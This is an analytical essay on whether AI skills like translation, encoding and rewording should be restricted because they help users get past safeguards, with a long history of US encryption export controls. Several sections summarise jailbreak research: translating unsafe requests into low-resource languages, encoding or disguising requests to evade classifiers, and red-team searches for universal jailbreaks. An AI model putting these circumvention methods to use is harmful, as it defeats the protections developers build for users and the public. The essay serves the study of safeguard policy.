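# Should AI capabilities be restricted because they help users get around safeguards?

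## Which capabilities are at issue, and who could restrict them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can translate text, convert it into another format, or reword it heavily without changing its meaning. Most people use these capabilities for ordinary reasons, but some use them to get help that the model's developer has tried to block, because a model may answer a request in another form that it would refuse in plain English. Developers, and the governments that regulate them, can restrict the capability, so that the model translates or converts text less well or does so for fewer people. They can instead leave the capability alone and repair the safeguard that failed.

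Restricting translation could affect many people. More than a billion people a month use Google to translate about a trillion words in almost 250 languages, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly write in a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, and that the languages whose share has grown fastest are Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. If a developer made its model worse at Burmese to protect a filter that works best in English, the model would become less useful to people who never tried to get around the filter.

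### Terms

A general capability is a skill with many ordinary uses, such as encoding, translating or rewriting text. Nearly every general capability is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so calling one dual-use does little by itself to show whether it should be restricted.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines a safeguard as a protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. The term covers refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and limits on who may use the system. Circumvention, or jailbreaking, means getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking a single behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of behaviours.

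Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Its maker cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it, and its safeguards are easy to remove. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an early overview by Clifford, cites a study that undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

"Capability" can mean two things. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses it for whatever a person can do with a model's help, so it counts a content filter or an identity check as a restriction on capabilities. In the narrower sense, a capability is something the model can do. A developer can block harmful answers in every language without making the model worse at translation, so someone can support the filter without supporting limits on the model's ability to translate.

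### Encoding, translation and obfuscation

Encoding means writing the same information in different symbols under a public rule, so reversing it requires no secret. Email software turns a photograph into a string of letters and digits so that it can pass through systems built for text, and web browsers similarly encode accented letters in an address. Programmers ask models to convert a table from one data format to another, or to work out why a customer's name arrived garbled. Encoding can weaken a safeguard when the model can read a format that the filter in front of it cannot.

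Translation lets people read menus, attend job interviews and follow official information in a language they do not speak. For speakers of small languages, it may be the only way to read most of what is online, and many of them still lack it. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents a Meta system as the first to handle more than 1,600 languages, though most of the world's 7,000 languages are still not covered. The paper also reports that models can often understand a small language that they cannot write reliably.

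Translation can weaken a safeguard because developers have built and tested most safeguards in a few widely used languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about twenty collections of safety data for French, Swahili and Hausa, and found that claims of multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages. Speakers of the poorly covered languages are the first people exposed. Work by Deng and colleagues from 2024, reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training data as in languages with a lot, even when users were not trying to provoke them.

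Obfuscation makes text or code harder to read or recognise without changing what it means or does. Software companies scramble their programs before shipping them, to slow copying. Researchers replace the names in medical records before sharing them, and a whistleblower may reword a statement so that its style does not reveal the writer. Obfuscation can also weaken a safeguard that responds to wording, because it changes the wording while keeping the meaning.

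All of this arises because the model can read more than the safeguard can recognise. Either restricting what the model can read or expanding what the safeguard can recognise would close the gap.

There is some evidence on the second route for translation. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating unsafe requests from English into languages with little training data raised the rate at which they got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. That figure still circulates but is out of date. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran a standard multilingual test on 13 newer models and found that the gap in unsafe answers between small and large languages had largely closed for the most capable models. However, one small open-weight model still gave unsafe answers 17.4 percentage points more often in the small languages.

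For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model set-ups in ten languages. Twenty-two of the set-ups failed most often in English. These included all 16 versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had simply failed to understand the Bengali and found that incomprehension accounted for about 2% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT models often still showed the older pattern.

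So only some models now have safeguards that work best in English. Grok's result is hardly a success, since it reflects weak protection in English. But the frontier models in the *ROK-FORTRESS* test narrowed the gap between languages while machine translation kept improving, which suggests that developers can fix the safeguard without weakening a model's ability to translate. Neither study isolates the cause or tests encoding or obfuscation.

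### Where a limit can sit

| Point of control | What a limit looks like there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Leaving material out of the training data, or training the model to refuse | The developer |
| Inputs and outputs | Filters that block a request or an answer | Whoever runs the model, usually the developer or a cloud company |
| The user's identity | Identity checks, special access for approved professionals, bans | The company that provides the service |
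| Export | A licence requirement before the product or know-how goes to foreigners | The government |
| The user's conduct | Criminal penalties or lawsuits for the harm done | Legislatures, police and courts |

The points at which a capability can be limited differ in how much the person applying the limit knows. At training time, the developer knows nothing about any user. By the time a case reaches court, a judge may know what the defendant asked for, what the AI produced and what happened next. Anderljung and Hazell argue on these grounds that limits on capabilities tend to be blunt, and that later measures can usually distinguish misuse from legitimate use more precisely. They still favour early limits where the harm would be very large and later measures would come too late.

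The three skills at issue are hard to limit through training. A developer can drop a collection of virology papers from the training data, but can't remove translation in the same way because, as Alastruey and colleagues explain, general models learn it from exposure to text in many languages. To remove the skill, a developer would probably have to remove the languages. Training the model to refuse certain requests is easier, but that adds a safeguard without removing the skill.

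Filters on inputs and outputs mostly rely on classifiers, smaller automated systems that read a request or an answer and block it if it looks harmful. Their typical error is to block a harmless request, which is called a false refusal. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

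Identity checks allow tiered access, in which vetted users such as security researchers or biologists get capabilities that the public version lacks. A company can also ban a user whose requests keep setting off its filters. Clifford points out that this monitoring means users lose some privacy, although a company can study patterns of misuse without having staff read individual conversations.

Governments act directly at the last two points. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before providing a product or know-how to foreigners. The United States long applied such controls to encryption, and in June 2026 it issued an export order against two Anthropic models. Laws on conduct punish what a person does with a tool rather than restricting the tool itself. In the United States, breaking into a computer network is punishable by up to ten years in prison, whatever software the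 intruder used. The weakness of these laws is that they apply only after an attempt, and only if someone finds the culprit.

Much of this scheme does not work for open-weight models. Once people run a model on their own machines, nobody else can filter their requests or check their identities, and governments cannot use export licences to recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The remaining restraints are any measures the developer took before release, which users can partly undo, and laws governing what users do. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a limit that applies only to closed models may not be effective for long.

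### Encryption as the precedent

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of guesses an eavesdropper would need to try every possibility. An ordinary computer can search all $2^{40}$ values of a 40-bit key, about a trillion, but no computer can search the $2^{128}$ values of a 128-bit key, roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Anyone who knows how a message was encoded can decode it, but an eavesdropper who knows exactly how a message was encrypted may still be unable to read it.

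People who argue about restricting AI skills cite encryption as a precedent because the two cases are so similar. Encryption is a general skill that protects bank transfers and medical records, but it also defeats monitoring by the police and intelligence agencies. Governments tried to restrict it through export controls and through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that the state can read messages under legal authority. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for information security and audit, drew the parallel within weeks of the June 2026 order. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with four earlier technologies for the research institute RAND, and advised caution about applying the encryption model to AI that is easy to obtain and may pose great risks.

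The analogy with encryption may not hold, because encryption software runs on the user's own machine, where its seller cannot see how it is used or take it back. Most frontier models run on their makers' servers, and every request passes through them. This makes a restriction on the capability much easier to enforce than it was for encryption, but also less necessary, since a developer that finds a hole in a filter can fix it for all users at once. We would need evidence to determine which effect is larger. The difference mostly disappears for open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines.

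The other difference is that encryption hides something its user already has, whereas a model can also produce something new. A wiretap that yields only scrambled text deprives the police of information, but a failed safeguard may give a user instructions that the user could not have written. How much worse that is depends on the capability gain, meaning how much the bypass adds to what the user could already do with a search engine, a textbook or another model. The danger in such an answer comes from its subject matter, so the ability to translate or encode it adds little if the model cannot produce dangerous content. This difference therefore makes a better case for guarding expertise in, for instance, biological weapons than for guarding translation.

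### What the evidence can show

Theory can show which quantities determine whether a restriction is worthwhile, such as how much legitimate use it prevents for each misuse it stops, but not what their values are.

The encryption record provides half a century of evidence on what governments demanded, what companies built in response and who got around the controls. But it is a single history with no comparison case, and the internet and online commerce were growing at the same time, so the effects of the controls are hard to isolate. A survey of foreign encryption products can establish whether blocked customers had alternatives, and wiretap statistics record how often encryption stopped an investigation that had begun. Neither covers the crimes that a restriction deterred, or the investigations that police never opened because they expected to fail. Other dual-use limits, such as those on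 copying tools or hacking software, show whether the pattern holds outside encryption, though they are less comparable to limits on AI.

Experiments on models come closest to isolating a cause, because a researcher can change one filter or remove one body of knowledge and hold the rest fixed. Their results go out of date quickly, as the 79% figure did, and the attackers are usually researchers with a budget and a deadline. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Limited disclosure also makes it harder to learn from developers' own practice. A company that sees millions of requests has better data than any outsider, so its decision to leave a skill unrestricted is informative, but it also earns money from that skill.

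The June 2026 order is the closest thing to a direct test of export controls on a language model. When ISACA published its comparison, the text of the order was still secret and the two sides disputed some key facts.

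## What theory says about restricting a general capability

Both sides of the debate mostly judge a restriction by the misuse it prevents and the ordinary use it disrupts. They disagree about what misusers do once a model stops helping them.

### The case for restriction

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make attacks cheaper and so allow more people to carry them out. Restricting a capability has the opposite effect, because some people will give up if a harmful answer takes a day to get instead of a minute.

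Casual misusers are the most likely to give up when misuse gets harder. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, although they worry about the highly motivated ones who do. Safeguards can also improve quickly. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time testers needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though they eventually got past every system. But this only partly supports restricting a capability, because it shows that better safeguards can also make misuse harder.

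A restriction may also give defenders time to prepare. How much time depends on how soon others offer the same capability. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the lead of closed models over open-weight ones has been shrinking. That lead may still be long enough to matter for a new and dangerous skill. Open-weight models can already translate and convert text, so restricting those skills in closed models would give defenders very little extra time.

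### The case against

Opponents of restriction point out that it burdens ordinary users whether or not it stops anyone, while a determined misuser can get the capability elsewhere. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper on computer security, discusses access controls in general and argues that limiting a single company's service does little to reduce overall misuse once models spread through open release, leaks or independent replication.

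But we can't assume that everyone switches. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as better locks that make a particular crime harder in a particular place. Displacement was the exception, contrary to the common view that criminals simply move, and where it happened it was on average smaller than the gain from prevention. The comparison with AI is loose, because a burglar has to find and learn another street, while a chatbot user can paste the same request into a rival product within seconds. Substitution is probably more common for AI than for burglary, but its rate has to be measured, and the encryption record offers some measurements.

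### A cost and benefit test

The two cases fit into one calculation:

$$\text{misuses prevented} = \text{attempts} \times \text{share blocked} \times (1 - \text{share that substitutes})$$

$$\text{cost} = \text{harmless requests} \times \text{false refusal rate} \times \text{cost of each refusal}$$

A restriction pays if the misuses prevented, multiplied by the harm each would have done, exceed the cost.

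Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 10 million encoded requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the harmless ones, and 80% of the blocked misusers find a substitute. The filter then stops 99 malicious requests but prevents only about 20 misuses, and it turns away about 200,000 harmless requests. It does more good than harm only if one misuse is at least roughly 10,000 times as harmful as one refusal.

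Malicious requests are so rare that a filter with those error rates blocks about 2,000 requests for every malicious one it stops, even though most people would call it accurate.

Anderljung and Hazell published an earlier version of this test, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

$$\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}} \times \frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{false positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{effect on misuses}}{\text{effect on uses}}$$

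The higher the product, the stronger the case for intervening. In the invented example, the first fraction is about 1 in 100,000 and the third is 99/2. The last is 0.2 because blocking a misuser prevents the misuse only a fifth of the time, while refusing a harmless request destroys all of its value. The product passes 1 when a misuse does about 10,000 times as much harm as a harmless use does good, which is the same answer.

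Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the example | Misuses prevented | False refusals | Refusals per misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (80% substitute) | 20 | 200,000 | 10,100 |
| 99% substitute | 1 | 200,000 | 202,000 |
| 10% substitute | 89 | 200,000 | 2,200 |
| Nobody substitutes | 99 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 80% substitute, false refusal rate of 0.05% | 20 | 5,000 | 250 |

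If the share of blocked misusers who switch to a substitute falls from 80% to 10%, the filter prevents four and a half times as much misuse for the same number of refusals. Eliminating substitution would add little more. The filter would still make about 2,000 refusals for each misuse it prevented, which is too many to justify it for minor misuse.

The size of the harm can outweigh every other factor. Suppose each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, so that the filter costs $200,000. If the malicious requests are attempts at scams that would each do $1,000 of damage, the filter costs more than it saves even if nobody substitutes. If they concern weapons, and one attempt in 10,000 would otherwise lead to a billion dollars of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 per attempt. The filter then prevents about $2 million of harm, ten times its cost, and remains worthwhile until substitution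 reaches 98%. These figures count only the harm that comes from the capability gain.

The risk of catastrophic harm therefore justifies filtering text about the subjects that pose it. It would justify filtering all encoded text only if no filter could recognise those subjects in encoded form.

### Where the inputs are slippery

The false refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are counted. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards on 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The undefended model refused 8% of the harmless prompts, so only the increase over 8% is due to a safeguard. The rate was 26% with a separate guard model and 39% with an added instruction that primed the model to refuse, although that instruction blocked nothing harmful.

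In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's newer classifiers, which target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, alongside real traffic. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. Encoded requests are more unusual than average traffic and would probably be wrongly refused more often.

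With low rates like this, a restriction looks far better compared with doing nothing than compared with a decent repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer repairs its classifier so that it can read encoded text, and that it then catches only 90% of malicious requests but refuses just 0.05% of harmless ones. With 80% substitution, the repaired classifier prevents 18 misuses and refuses 5,000 harmless requests. The blunt filter prevents about two more misuses but refuses another 195,000 harmless requests, or some 108,000 for each additional misuse prevented.

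The share blocked is also easy to overstate, because misusers try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 69 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The test should use the share of misusers who never get through, which depends on whether the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

Some refusals do more harm than others. A programmer who has to decode a string by hand loses a minute, while someone who can't read a hospital letter may lose much more. If 1% of the 200,000 refusals each do 100 times as much harm as the others, the total harm roughly doubles. An average over all users would hide this, especially if the most harmful refusals fall mostly on speakers of a few small languages.

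### Delay as a benefit

The test treats a blocked misuser as either stopped or fully served elsewhere. Many would be merely slower. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a model of this, in which the yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,g(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $g(t)$ the distribution of time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. A developer estimates $R$ for a world without its AI assistant and again for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference between the two estimates is the risk the assistant adds.

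In the theoretical model, safeguards add time to a project, so a safeguard that everyone can eventually get around may still prevent most of the harm. Suppose that a dangerous project takes an untrained person 40 weeks alone and 10 weeks with unguarded AI, and that evading the safeguards adds 20 weeks. The project now takes 30 weeks with AI, and everyone who would give up between week 10 and week 30 fails. If evasion added more than 30 weeks, working alone would be faster and the AI would be no help.

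Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, risk crossed the acceptable threshold only after three months, because the people they modelled needed a long time to do damage. A developer that fixed such problems within one month would stay below the threshold. They describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It suits misuse that takes a long time, and a one-month fix would give much less protection where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

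The benefit of restricting an AI's ability to translate and encode text depends on how much time this would add for users trying to get around safeguards. A user who can run the text through a free translation website would lose a few minutes.

### The theoretical limit on filtering

There would be no need to restrict a general capability if filters could be perfect. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter much weaker than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also proved that filtering answers faces a similar barrier.

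This result establishes that such models exist. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), concedes that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way, but replies, fairly, that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. Still, the proof doesn't show how often a filter fails on the models people actually use, how long an attacker needs, or whether the resulting answer is any good. In terms of the test, the share blocked could well be 99%, although nobody can guarantee 100%.

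Anthropic's experience fits that reading. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Disguising a request also tends to make the answer worse. One method of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

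Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, and that filters need access to the model's internals. The second conclusion looks right, and Anthropic's system already uses signals from inside the model. The first holds for anyone who wants a guarantee, but Anthropic got substantial protection while cutting the computation its classifiers need to a fortieth of what an earlier design needed.

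The proof does not support removing a skill either, because the barrier to filtering prompts comes from the difference in computing power between the model and the filter. That difference remains if a developer drops one language or format.

### Capability control as a separate goal

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument for hard limits. Developers usually train a model to follow human intentions and values, which is called alignment, at the same time as they train it to avoid dangerous behaviour. Siddiqui and colleagues think combining the two is a mistake because alignment depends on context. A question may be fine in a classroom and harmful elsewhere, so people who want to misuse a model can pretend to be in a classroom. They want developers to forbid some behaviours in every context,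 such as giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, and to enforce this through the training data, the model's weights and the controls around the finished system.

Advocates of removing dangerous knowledge from models concede that the approach has limits. Knowledge of virology is useful for vaccine research as well as weapons. A model may be able to infer deleted knowledge from the harmless facts that remain. Many of the controls don't work on open-weight models. Most methods also suppress a capability without removing it, and current tests often can't distinguish the two. Some critics say that knowledge in a large model is too entangled to remove. Advocates answer that making it harder to extract is still worthwhile, since most attackers have limited resources.

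That answer is convincing for pathogens but does not apply to translation. A hard limit needs a behaviour that nobody should ever get from the model, and whether a translation is harmful depends on the text. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that controlling capabilities causes most of the performance loss in safety training, with false refusals as a visible symptom. If so, developers should keep hard limits few and narrow.

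Siddiqui and colleagues count filters as capability control, so a developer can accept their whole argument and leave the model's language skills intact. Anderljung and Hazell favour early limits where the harm is large and later measures fall short, but they also look for restrictions that are well targeted. One of their examples is a model built specifically to remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated images, which probably does more harm than good. Translation has too many other uses for a restriction on it to be well targeted.

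### Whether the skills can be separated from understanding

A developer who still wanted to remove translation would need to do so without damaging the model's grasp of language, and there is some evidence that this is possible. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed two languages. Leaving out those documents lowered the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.3 to 9.8, but changed scores on understanding and reasoning by at most 4%.

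So translation can be separated from understanding, but the separation may hurt ordinary users more than misusers. The weakened models still conveyed the main point of a sentence but lost details: one dropped the word "immediately", and another changed a man's children to his family. Ordinary users need those details, while a misuser trying to get a request past a filter may only need the model to get the gist, although missing details would matter in technical instructions. The skill also came back easily. When Shao and colleagues restored only the documents containing direct translations, about a seventh of what they had removed, the score recovered to 20.2.

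*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained first on texts paired with their translations, and then on unpaired text, did better at both translation and general language understanding than models trained for as long on unpaired text alone. Both groups learned from the same bilingual material. Withholding translations might therefore reduce a model's general ability too, even if the loss was too small to show in the experiment by Shao and colleagues.

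Users can also put some of the missing knowledge into the prompt. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) made artificial languages that no model could have seen and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 word lists, example sentences and notes on grammar. This helped the model understand the languages but barely helped it write them. Translations in both directions remained too poor for practical use, so for now prompting is a weak substitute for training.

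Encoding looks harder to isolate. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that a model trained on simple letter-substitution codes could work out new ones from examples. There are about $2^{88}$ such codes, far too many to memorise, so the model must have learned a general method. A developer could not remove that ability by deleting a list of known codes. Rewording is probably the hardest to remove, since any model that can summarise or simplify text can also reword it.

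## The history of US export controls on encryption, 1949 to 2000

The United States restricted exports of encryption from the early Cold War until 2000, when it dropped most of the limits on ordinary commercial products. Hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption when the controls began, but banks and online shops depended on it by 2000. The history shows how one restriction on a general capability fared as more people came to use that capability legitimately.

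### Two kinds of licence

The Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide which goods and technical data needed a licence, largely without public comment or judicial review, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996), a study that Congress requested. American controls had real force at the time. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that the United States then accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy and still had its wartime systems of rationing and censorship. Both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, although they give the policy more credit than most of its critics do.

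Two government departments issued licences. The State Department controlled munitions, a category that covered much more than weapons, and the Commerce Department controlled dual-use goods. The National Research Council's comparison of the two systems shows how much depended on which list a product was on:

| | Munitions (State Department) | Dual-use goods (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| What the list covered | Broad categories of "inherently military" items | Items above a stated level of performance |
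| Approval before export | Generally needed for each sale | Generally not needed |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Availability from foreign suppliers | Officials could ignore it | Officials had to consider it |

The government put encryption on the munitions list in 1954. This made sense when nearly all the customers were armies, embassies and spies, but encryption stayed on the list long after companies had begun to need it. A munitions licence named the product and the final customer, but manufacturers who sold through resellers often did not know who that customer was. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company would allow for buying even a large computer system.

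The last row of the table, on foreign availability, mattered most in the long run. Diffie and Landau write that munitions law did not address whether a refusal would keep the product from the buyer. The National Research Council says more precisely that the State Department could consider foreign availability but did not have to. This makes some sense for weapons, since a government may reasonably refuse to sell missiles to an enemy even if a rival would sell them. It makes less sense for a general-purpose product, because the refusal loses a sale and may change nothing else. In terms of the cost and benefit test, the State Department could refuse a licence without estimating how many blocked buyers would find a substitute. Congress first recommended weighing foreign availability in 1969, but in the law that governed the Commerce Department's system, not the State Department's.

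The rules had exceptions, which created a form of tiered access. By the mid-1990s, banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could generally get a licence to use strong encryption abroad. Products that handled only money transactions or only checked a user's identity could be exported under the lighter system.

Export controls do little if a country's allies sell the same goods, so from 1949 the Western allies coordinated their rules through the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members included Japan, Australia and most of western Europe. CoCom existed mainly to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. In principle, a Soviet buyer who could not get an American cipher machine would also be refused one in Paris or Tokyo. Members often needed licences even to sell to one another.

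### From controlling research to controlling products

In the 1970s encryption stopped being a government specialty. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for its sensitive but unclassified data, and businesses began using it too. IBM's original design used 128-bit keys, but the adopted version used 56-bit keys after the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recommended changes. Around the same time, academics including Whitfield Diffie invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

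The government also tried to restrict encryption research. An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers gave the talk after consulting the university's lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and later lifted it. Under an agreement between the NSA and researchers, starting in 1980, researchers could choose to show the agency their papers before publication, and it asked for few changes.

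Diffie and Landau call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure, but they think officials learned from it that they could still control deployment. A mathematician could publish a method, but most people would use encryption only if a company built it into a product they already owned, and companies needed licences to export products with encryption.

### How an export rule weakened products at home

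No American law restricted the use of encryption within the United States, but the export rules had much the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products that it could export. Encryption works well only if engineers design it in from the beginning, so it was hard to strengthen a finished export product for the home market. Selling two versions was expensive, the versions still had to work with each other, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker one.

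Many companies therefore sold the weaker version of their products everywhere. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history that draws on interviews with people involved in the policy, describes the export rules as de facto domestic controls. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else, but most Americans ended up with the weaker one because the stronger one was too much trouble to get.

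The effect of export controls on the American encryption market was at least partly intended. The National Research Council concluded from its discussions with senior officials that the controls had two main purposes. They were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed, since any company that wanted a licence had to explain its product in detail. Diffie and Landau go further and argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for their effect on the American market as for their effect abroad.

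If a similar rule made a developer weaken an AI model's translation ability before exporting it, and the developer found it too expensive to maintain two models, Americans would get the weakened one too. Any assessment of the rule would then have to count their loss, even though the rule was aimed at foreigners.

### The 40-bit line

The US government wanted to allow exports of civilian encryption while restricting military encryption. It could distinguish civilian from military aircraft by how the manufacturer had equipped them and who was buying them. But military and civilian users run encryption software on the same ordinary office computers, so officials tried to sort products by strength instead, much as a law might allow hunting rifles and forbid artillery. Diffie and Landau explain that strength does not separate the two uses, because encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank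 transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on a 40-bit limit on encryption keys. Mass-market software within that limit could move to the Commerce Department's less strict export controls if it used one of two approved RSA methods and users could not alter the encryption or its key length. The State Department also gave each company test data and a key, and checked that the product encrypted the data correctly.

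Diffie and Landau estimated that a 1992 personal computer could try all $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys in about a month. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, and each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would take $2^{16}$ = 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years.

Both searches take less time as computers get faster, though the ratio between their times stays the same. Suppose that computers double in speed every 18 months. A 40-bit search that took a month in 1992 would take about two days in 1998. A 56-bit search would still take one computer about 340 years, but the keys can be divided among many machines, and 10,000 of them would finish in less than two weeks. At this rate of improvement, each additional bit adds 18 months of protection, so going from 40 to 56 bits adds 24 years.

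A fixed limit on key length therefore gets stricter every year without anyone amending it, because the permitted products protect their users less and less. The National Research Council's committee recommended raising the threshold periodically as technology advanced, as Tech Monitor reported. The government did raise it, but slowly:

| Date | What companies could export fairly freely | Possible keys | Work compared with 40 bits |
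|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 1 |
| 1997 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to develop key recovery | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 65,536 |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products, without the promise | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 65,536 |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a review | No limit | No limit |

Key recovery, which is related to key escrow, gave the government a way to access encrypted data. By the time the government dropped it as a condition for export, customers wanted 128-bit keys. Engineers could argue that this was more than most customers needed, since the computers using the encryption were easier to break into than the encryption itself. But strong encryption cost about as much to build and run as weak encryption, so customers saw no reason to accept less.

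The 40-bit limit was too low to protect a company's product plans for long, but it could still have been too high for mass surveillance by the NSA. The agency's equipment had only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If only a few people encrypted their messages, the agency could treat encryption itself as a sign that a message was interesting. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency could have broken any particular message but could not have scanned them all.

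### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. He said he would share it only with other Americans, but it quickly spread around the world, which made the limits look easy to evade. Jarvis and Martin report that US Customs opened an investigation in 1993 and that prosecutors announced in 1996, without giving a reason, that they would bring no charges.

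Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision not to prosecute. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface designed for scanners. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and turn the text back into a working program. The government did not try to stop publication, apparently because it was unwilling to test in court whether it could require a license for a book. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the sequence of events, since the prosecutors never explained their decision.

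PGP is good evidence that a determined foreigner could get strong encryption, but weaker evidence that the controls had stopped working. Most people use only the encryption that comes with their email or browser, and the controls still applied to the companies that made those products.

### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In 1996 the National Research Council published its conclusions after an 18-month study. Of the committee's 16 members, who came from government, industry and science, 13 received security clearances, which made it harder to dismiss their conclusions on the grounds that they had not seen the secret evidence. The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It said products containing 56-bit DES should be easy to export, but did not recommend abolishing the controls. Many opponents of the controls had expected a panel with so many former officials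 to back the administration.

The administration made a smaller change on November 15, 1996, when President Clinton ordered the transfer of nonmilitary encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The department's rules took effect at the end of the year, according to its *Encryption (Section 742.15)*. The transfer should have brought encryption under the system that considered foreign availability, but encryption was treated differently from other software. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) notes that the Commerce Department exempted other software if it was publicly available or if foreign suppliers already offered it, but did not apply those exemptions to encryption software. Staff from the State Department moved to Commerce to run the new system, and companies had reason to think that little had changed.

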